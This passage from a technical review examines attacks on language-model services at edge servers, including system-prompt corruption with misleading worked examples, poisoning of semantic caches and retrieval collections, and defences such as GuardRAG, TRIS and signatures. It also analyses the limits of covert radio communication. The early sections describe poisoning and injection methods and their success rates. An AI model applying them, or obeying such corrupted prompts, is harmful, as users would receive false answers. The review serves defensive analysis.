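A poisoned document affects only the questions for which it is retrieved, whereas a corrupted system prompt affects every request. Guo and Cai tested several ways of corrupting the system prompt on five models, with tasks such as sorting spam and finding flaws in code. Corrupting it with plain instructions worked on every model and task. A model told that the code it would see had no vulnerabilities stopped reporting flaws it had previously found.

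A subtler method gives the model worked examples that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. One example compared 9.7 with 9.8 by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. This gives the correct result for that pair but would make 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 is larger than 8. An operator who checked only the answers in the examples would miss the problem. The method worked well on ordinary models, less well on large reasoning models and poorly on a smaller one. Guo and Cai rate effectiveness in broad categories and give no success rates.

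In this threat model, the attacker can already change the prompt. The attacker could get that access, for example, through software flaws, a compromised program library or interception of the connection between the developer and the model. Interception poisons the service only if the server saves what it receives. A system prompt is short and rarely changes, so the operator can easily protect it by comparing it with an approved copy before each use.

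### Cached answers

Semantic caches match questions by their embeddings and reuse whole answers. If a stored answer is false, the error reaches the user directly. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a document is poisoned instead, the model also sees other documents and might reject the false one.

An ordinary user can plant a harmful answer in the cache. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies. The attacker writes a prompt that produces a harmful answer but has nearly the same embedding as a question other people are likely to ask. The cache stores the answer and later returns it to someone who asks that question. The attack triggered the wrong stored answer 86 per cent of the time.

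Timing limits the attack. If the cache already holds a genuine answer to the question, the attacker's prompt may retrieve that answer and store nothing new. The attacker therefore does best with questions nobody has asked recently. An edge server with few users would probably give the attacker more such questions than a busy national service, but a planted answer would also reach fewer people.

Operators can be tempted to make the cache less strict, since every reused answer saves computing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues show why that is risky even without an attacker. If a stored answer is correct for a share c of questions, and the cache returns it for a share h, then:

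share of reused answers that are wrong ≥ 1 − c/h

If a cached answer suits 20 per cent of questions but the cache returns it for 30 per cent, it is wrong at least a third of the time it is returned.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a defence that checks stored questions for extra text. A poisoned entry usually contains a version of the real question plus text that produces the false answer. Deleting the extra text makes the entry more similar to the new user's question, while deleting part of a genuine question usually makes it less similar. The software also checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. The defence blocked 82.0 to 98.2 per cent of poisoned entries and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of valid ones. These wrong rejections do little harm, because the model answers the question again.

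*LaCache* (2026) reports that its defence stopped every attack of one type with almost no added delay. But according to Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the defence can miss a wrong answer that is worded much like the right one, as with "safe to take" and "not safe to take". Giving each user a separate cache, the remedy for timing leaks, also prevents users from poisoning each other's answers.

### What the edge adds

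None of these experiments used an edge server, so their results have to be carried over by argument.

An edge server might hold a small collection of documents, such as a hospital's procedures or a town's notices. If few genuine documents cover a subject, a poisoned one can more easily reach the top five search results. Large collections are vulnerable too. In a test with 156,777 documents from a security company, Thornton got poisoned documents into first or second place for all three questions tried, after optimising them for the company's search model. Documents optimised for a different collection failed all three times. Small collections are easier to check, since a person can read 200 documents but not 156,777. The size of a collection probably matters less than who can add documents to it.

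Xie and colleagues argue, but do not test, that checking data is especially important at the edge because the data can come from many devices. For example, the operator of a traffic assistant that accepts reports from passing phones cannot know every contributor, and someone with 20 accounts can make a false report look widely confirmed. Requiring a verified subscription for each contributor would make this attack more expensive.

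Fine-tuning on users' data could make an attack harder to undo. An operator can delete a poisoned document, but has no simple way to delete what a model learned from it, and may have to restore an older version of the model. In one arrangement, each device trains its own copy and sends the changes to the server, which averages them. If the server limits each device's change to size C, one attacker among n devices can move the average by at most:

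C / n

One device can move the average by 0.1 per cent of the permitted change when there are 1,000 devices, but by 5 per cent when there are only 20 at one site. Without a limit, it could move the average by any amount. Even a small share may be enough to affect answers on a rare subject about which no other device has sent anything. These calculations do not show how much an answer would change.

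### When a radio attacker can poison a store

A radio attacker can poison a data store only by changing data that the service will save or by gaining permission to add data. If a maintenance robot uploads reports without TLS over a link that lacks integrity protection, an attacker on that link could change a report before it reaches the search index. An attacker could also change documents that an edge server downloads over an unprotected wireless backhaul. An eavesdropper might read a password sent in plain text and later use it to log in and add documents.

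Such an attacker would gain more from poisoning the data store than from changing single prompts, since one successful change could affect answers for months. TLS prevents these changes in transit and protects the password.

A jammer could stop a correction from reaching an edge server with a wireless backhaul, though it cannot add false content. If the server misses the withdrawal of a safety notice, it will keep quoting that notice. Documents therefore need an expiry date or a visible date of last update.

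Most of the attacks described here require only ordinary access. An attacker can fill a shared cache from an ordinary account, or plant a document through an upload form or an editable web page. TLS protects these submissions in transit just as it protects those of other users.

### Signatures and filters

To protect stored data, Xie and colleagues recommend tracing its source, signing it and keeping old versions. Signatures rely on a hash, a short value that is computed from a document's text and changes if the text is altered. The contributor signs the hash with a secret key, so the server can check who submitted the document and whether anyone has changed it since. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many documents in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value represents the whole collection. Checking one document among a million against that value takes about 20 hashes.

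These methods would reveal that someone had edited files on a server in a street cabinet, provided the operator kept the signing key and the approved final hash elsewhere. They do not show whether a document is true, because a contributor can sign a false report either dishonestly or after copying it in good faith from a poisoned website. They are more useful after an attack, when the operator can find everything from the same source and restore an earlier version. Cached answers need a similar record of the documents behind them, or a false answer may remain in the cache after the operator deletes the document that caused it.

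*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) filters documents by their content. It removes tight groups of similar documents from the search results, because poisoned documents written for the same question tend to resemble one another. With this defence, attacks using five PoisonedRAG documents succeeded on average 1 to 8 per cent of the time, depending on the collection of questions, or 6 to 16 per cent if the attacker had optimised the documents for the search model. An attacker who knew about the defence still succeeded 23 per cent of the time. GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three, so it would not stop CorruptRAG's single document. It can also remove correct documents, and when several of these said the same thing in different words, accuracy dropped from 90 to 72 per cent. It might similarly remove twenty honest reports of the same road closure.

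TRIS, the defence by Munir and colleagues, combines three checks. One groups documents by meaning and keeps the largest group, and another rejects documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question. These two checks together cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 67 to 3 per cent on one set of questions. Rewording the opening to evade the second check raised the rate to 32 per cent. Adding the third check, in which a language model compares each document with its own knowledge, reduced it to 15 per cent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

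Two weaknesses of TRIS matter particularly for edge servers. When the search returned only five documents, grouping became unreliable and attacks succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time, so a server that retrieves few documents to save computation would lose most of the protection. The third check also doesn't work for information the model lacks. It was inconclusive on all ten questions about events after the model's training, and a local collection exists largely to supply such information.

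Chunking, reranking and hybrid retrieval are reasonable first defences because they also improve ordinary searches, although reranking needs extra computation for every candidate. The operator should keep advice that could hurt someone if it is wrong in a separate collection that only named staff can change and that excludes public contributions.

### Why trusted hardware does not detect false content

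Xie and colleagues list two other defences against poisoning, trusted execution environments and secure multi-party computation, but note that both require a lot of computing, storage and communication. Neither would detect a false document, even with unlimited resources.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps other software on the same machine from reading or changing the data inside. It can also prove to a remote user which program it is running. These protections would help against an intruder on the edge server who tried to alter the system prompt in memory. But if a contributor submits a false document through the normal upload form, the protected program will still index and retrieve it.

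Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data, but it does not ensure that the data they submit are honest. Suppose three clinics want the average dose of a drug they prescribe. Two submit 40 milligrams, and a dishonest one submits 400. The method correctly calculates (40 + 40 + 400) / 3 = 160 milligrams.

The secrecy can even make poisoning harder to find, because nobody can see the 400 among the individual submissions. With some extra computation, the clinics could have the calculation reject anything above 100 milligrams, but the dishonest clinic could then submit 100 and still raise the average from 40 to 60.

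## Hiding transmissions as a defence against all four attacks

Encryption, filters and signatures each deal with only some of the four threats. Xie and colleagues propose a defence that would weaken all four by hiding both the transmissions and the server's computing. It relies on covert communication, which means transmitting so weakly, or masking the signal so well, that an observer cannot tell whether a transmission is taking place. They reason that attackers cannot target activity they don't know about.

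### Does an attacker have to detect a signal first?

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before attacking, an outsider has to detect a wireless transmission or a running model.
2. The service can hide both.
3. A single defence therefore weakens all four attacks, and costs less than a separate defence against each.

Xie and colleagues add that separate defences can weaken each other. For example, raising the transmission power to overcome a jammer also makes the signal easier to overhear.

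The first premise is true of some attacks and false of others:

| Threat | Attack that a hidden radio link would hinder | Attack that it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | Recording a phone's traffic off the air | Reading an unencrypted satellite backhaul, or timing a shared cache |
| Jamming | Transmitting noise only when the phone transmits | Transmitting noise all the time |
| Prompt injection | Altering a prompt on an unprotected link | Planting instructions in a web page or a log |
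| Prompt poisoning | Altering a report on its way to the search index | Uploading a false document, or filling a shared cache from an ordinary account |

An attacker can carry out the attacks in the last column without knowing when or where anyone is transmitting. Xie and colleagues partly concede this, writing that covert communication does not directly filter application-layer attacks. They call it a first line of defence that prevents targeted injections over the air. But those injections work only when the app lacks TLS and the link lacks integrity protection, so hiding the link helps mainly in that case.

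Hiding transmissions is less effective against jamming, because a hidden signal has to be very weak. If a constant jammer raised the noise at the user's receiver tenfold, a hidden link would carry about a tenth as much data, while an ordinary link with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the original noise would lose only a third of its capacity. The sender could restore the hidden link's capacity by raising the power, but that would reveal the transmission.

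### What counts as hidden

An observer measures the received signal and decides whether anyone is transmitting. There are two ways to be wrong. The observer can raise a false alarm when the sender is silent, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, require that even the observer's best test satisfies:

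α + β ≥ 1 − ε

An observer who ignores the receiver and always answers "yes" has α = 1 and β = 0, and one who tosses a coin has α = β = 0.5. In both cases α + β = 1, so ε measures how much the observer gains by listening. At ε = 0.1, an observer who starts with even odds will be right at most 55 per cent of the time.

The definition covers only what the observer learns from the signal. It does not cover what someone could guess without a receiver, such as that phones are in use in a busy café at lunchtime.

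### The square-root law

Noise fluctuates, but its average becomes more predictable the longer an observer measures it. Over n measurements, the total noise power grows in proportion to n, while its typical random variation grows only in proportion to √n. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that the sender's total power has to stay within that variation to stay hidden, so the power per measurement must shrink as 1/√n. The number of bits that can get through then grows only as √n, which is known as the square-root law.

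For a simple numerical example, suppose the user and the observer receive the signal equally well, and both the signal and the noise are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio and n the number of real channel uses, each carrying one number. A channel W hertz wide offers 2W of these uses per second.

For the observer's best test, α + β = 1 − V. Here V is the total variation distance, which runs from 0, when noise alone looks exactly like noise plus signal, to 1, when the observer can always tell them apart. A standard inequality limits V:

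V ≤ √(nD/2), where D = ½[ln(1 + s) − s/(1 + s)] ≈ s²/4

D is the relative entropy, another measure of how different the two cases look, for a single channel use. Substituting s²/4 for D gives V ≤ s√n/(2√2). To keep V below ε, the sender therefore needs:

s ≤ 2√2·ε/√n

Each channel use can carry ½log₂(1 + s) bits, which is about s/(2 ln 2) when s is small. Over n uses, the total is:

bits ≈ (√2/ln 2)·ε√n ≈ 2.04·ε√n

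A 20-megahertz channel offers 10⁸ channel uses in 2.5 seconds. With ε = 0.1, the signal must be about 35,000 times weaker than the noise, and the sender can transmit about 2,040 bits, or some 60 tokens of text at four bytes each. Doubling the length of a message quadruples the time it takes:

| Message | Bits | Time at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 tokens of text | 2,040 | 2.5 seconds |
| A 300-token answer | 9,600 | 55 seconds |
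| A 500-token prompt | 16,000 | 2.6 minutes |
| Split-inference values for 500 tokens | 32.8 million | 20 years |

These figures are slightly conservative. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) calculates V directly instead of using the inequality. In this example, an exact calculation allows about a quarter more power, enough for 80 tokens. Sending each token's number in the model's vocabulary, at 17 bits, instead of its letters would nearly double that total. Better coding would add little more. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves that if the total relative entropy may not exceed δ, no code can carry more than about √(nδ)/ln 2 bits over a long transmission. Setting δ = 2ε² gives the same 2.04·ε√n.

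The observer's position matters far more. If the observer's signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower than the user's, the sender can transmit about 204,000 bits in the same 2.5 seconds, which is more than enough for a chatbot. If the observer has a clear view from a quarter of the user's distance, the total drops to about 130 bits, or four tokens. As with physical-layer security, the sender usually doesn't know which case applies.

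The limit also covers everything the observer hears, so it doesn't reset with each message. If a user sends 100 of the 60-token messages, and the observer knows the time slots and adds up the measurements, the sum of the two error probabilities falls from about 0.92 for one message to about 0.32 for all 100. The same allowance spread over an hour of listening would permit about 2,400 tokens in total, or a few long answers.

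### The secret that both sides need

In the basic scheme, the sender and the user must share a secret in advance. In one version that Bash and colleagues describe, the secret identifies a small random subset of the available channel uses. The user listens only to those, while the observer has to measure every channel use and mostly hears noise. Identifying one channel use among 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, so the secret is longer than the message it protects. Later schemes need a shorter secret, or none if the observer has a noisier channel than the user.

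The two sides cannot agree on this secret by exchanging messages in the open, as TLS does, because the exchange would reveal that they intended to communicate. An operator could perhaps generate the secret from the key on the phone's SIM card. The hidden link would then depend on cryptography, although Xie and colleagues present covert communication as a lightweight alternative to it.

### Uncertain noise and friendly jammers

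The square-root law assumes that the observer knows the average noise level exactly. In practice, the noise level changes as receivers drift with temperature and nearby transmitters come and go. An observer who is unsure of the noise level cannot tell whether a small rise comes from a hidden signal, however long the measurement lasts. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to n, the number of channel uses, rather than to its square root.

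He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, calculated how much power this allows. Suppose the true noise lies somewhere between the expected level divided by ρ and the expected level multiplied by ρ, with every value in decibels equally likely. The observer's received signal, as a fraction of the expected noise, must then satisfy:

s ≤ ρ^(2ε−1) − 1/ρ

An uncertainty of 1 decibel either way makes ρ about 1.26. With ε = 0.1, the signal can be 3.7 per cent as strong as the noise. If the user receives it equally well and the noise is at the expected level, the same 2.5 seconds can carry about 2.65 million bits, 1,300 times as many as before.

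Earlier work allowed about 12 times more power than this because it assumed the noise was always at the worst level for the observer. He et al. show that an observer with a well-chosen threshold would detect a transmission at that power essentially every time.

This uncertainty may not last, because an observer can measure the noise while nobody is transmitting and use the result later, which restores the square-root limit. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, prevent this with a friendly jammer that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next, so the observer learns little about the noise in the current slot from earlier measurements. The jammer does not need to know whether the sender is transmitting, and the method works against any test the observer might use.

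*Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026) lists many variations, including jammers that transmit only when the sender is silent, groups of jammers, and jammers on drones. All of them require a mobile operator to add interference to its own network. The noise also reaches the user and anyone else nearby. An observer with several antennas might be able to suppress it, just as a base station can suppress a hostile jammer.

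### Hiding an always-on base station

A base station reveals its presence because phones need its broadcasts to connect. It also sends scheduling messages that outsiders can read, so hiding a phone's data would achieve little if those messages still revealed when the data was coming. The phone and the base station would instead have to work out the transmission times from their shared secret.

An operator could still hide a faint extra signal underneath the base station's normal one. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, assume a well-informed observer who knows the protocol and subtracts the public signal as accurately as possible. The subtraction is never perfect, and the leftover error acts as extra noise:

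bits ≈ [(σ_W² + σ_e²)/σ_B²] × √(nδ)/ln 2

Here σ_W² is the observer's receiver noise, σ_e² is the leftover error, and σ_B² is the user's noise. If the leftover error is as large as the observer's noise, the sender can hide twice as much, or about 130 tokens in the 2.5-second example. The base station's public signal therefore provides much less cover than its strength might suggest. The formula applies only if the observer knows the size of the leftover error. Unpredictable interference from other users could raise the limit, as with uncertain noise.

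A transmitter that is always on can more practically hide which of its transmissions are real. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which the transmitter sends random symbols whenever it has no message. These look like coded data, so the transmitter can hide real messages among them without slowing down. A base station could do this because nobody expects it to be silent. Similarly, a chatbot could send packets of one size at a fixed rate. The drawback is that the transmitter constantly uses the radio channel, and a phone that hid its prompts this way would also constantly use its battery.

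### The simulated edge server

Xie and colleagues tested their proposal in a simulation, not on radio equipment. They placed one user, one edge server and one observer at random in a square 50 metres on a side. The observer monitors both the radio signal and the processor's emissions, and tries to detect when the server is handling sensitive text and when it is sending the result. At each stage, the observer's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection must add up to at least 1 − ε.

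The server divides tokens into ordinary ones and sensitive ones, such as a user's identity. It processes the ordinary tokens at a fixed speed of up to 3 gigahertz, then speeds up to as much as 5 gigahertz for the sensitive ones to give the observer less time to record them. It then slows down again and transmits the result at up to 10 milliwatts. The software sets the higher speed and the transmission power together to minimise total delay within a shared energy budget.

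Relaxing the covertness requirement by raising ε shortened the delay, because the server could compute faster and transmit at higher power. The delay stopped falling between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 because the server had already reached its maximum power and speed. At ε = 0.05 and 0.1, the delay also fell as the share of ordinary tokens rose, but at higher values of ε it fluctuated.

The plateau shows where the simulated hardware reaches its limit, which is useful for choosing settings. It does not measure how well the method stops an attack, because the simulated observer only tries to detect activity. Xie and colleagues compare only different settings of their own system, with no baseline such as TLS or another defence. They also hide only the server's work and its reply. The simulation omits the phone's transmission of the prompt, which an attacker would need to intercept to alter the prompt.

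The division into ordinary and sensitive tokens is the hardest assumption to defend. A language model generates its answer in order, and sensitive words are scattered through it, so the server cannot finish all the ordinary ones first. The server also cannot detect that the next word will be a diagnosis until it has done most of the computing for that word. Ordinary words aren't necessarily safe either, because the model computes each one from everything before it. The emissions while it generates "with food" may still carry traces of an earlier drug name.

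Running the processor faster may not shorten the exposure much. Xie and colleagues model the decode phase, in which memory speed is usually the limit, so a faster processor would spend more of its time waiting for data. Even if decoding sped up in proportion, going from 3 to 5 gigahertz would shorten the exposure by only 40 per cent. It would also raise power use 4.6 times under the usual formula, in which power rises with the cube of processor speed. An observer who noticed the increase would know when the sensitive words were coming, unless dummy work hid it.

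Some of the other settings are hard to match to a real service. The task is 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, far more than a text conversation. Another setting, 0.02, is the factor that converts the processor's activity into interference on the radio channel, which helps to mask the transmission. If it applies to the processor's power, the same formula implies that the server would emit about half a watt of interference at 3 gigahertz, more than 50 times the maximum power of its own transmitter. Emissions that strong would be surprising, because attackers with sensitive receivers have had trouble recognising a graphics processor's activity from seven metres away.

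Xie and colleagues consider only one user to keep the trade-off between delay and security clear, and they leave shared servers to future work. With several users, hidden transmissions would have to share the same power and computing budget.

### What each defence stops and what it costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Reading or altering text between the app and the service | Packet sizes and timing, jamming, hostile documents | Usually one extra round trip at the start, and 22 bytes per record |
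| Padding, or fixed-rate packets | Much of what packet sizes reveal, and timing too if the rate is fixed | Jamming, altered prompts, hostile documents | Extra data, about 4 kilobytes per second for a fixed-rate text stream |
| Content checks | Some false or hostile text, whichever way it arrives | Eavesdropping, jamming, well-disguised text | Rejected valid documents, and up to 19 seconds per question for the slowest check in TRIS |
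| Covert transmission and dummy computing | Some attacks that depend on noticing a transmission or a running model | Constant jamming, hostile documents, attacks beyond the radio link | Very low data rates or added interference, a shared secret, and extra computing |

A service can encrypt its traffic with TLS, pad its packets and check its documents without any of these measures weakening the others. None of them stops jamming. Stopping it requires wider channels, more robust modulation or a change of frequency. Xie and colleagues warn of a conflict where higher transmission power helps eavesdroppers. This matters much less once TLS protects the text, and is most serious for covert communication, which cannot use higher power at all.

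Xie and colleagues also argue that the existing defences use too many resources. That is fair for some, such as secure multi-party computation, but not for encryption, since an ordinary laptop can encrypt text millions of times faster than a chatbot produces it. By contrast, sending a 300-token answer over a hidden link would take nearly a minute if the observer were as close to the transmitter as the user is, while a model that generates 75 tokens per second needs only four seconds to write it.

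Covert communication makes more sense when the fact that someone is transmitting must be kept secret. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a medical implant whose signals could reveal that its owner is ill, and Sobers and colleagues mention people organising under an authoritarian government. Someone in that position might accept a minute's wait for an answer from a language model. They would still need TLS, because the hidden link ends at the base station. The service would also still have to check the documents the answer draws on.
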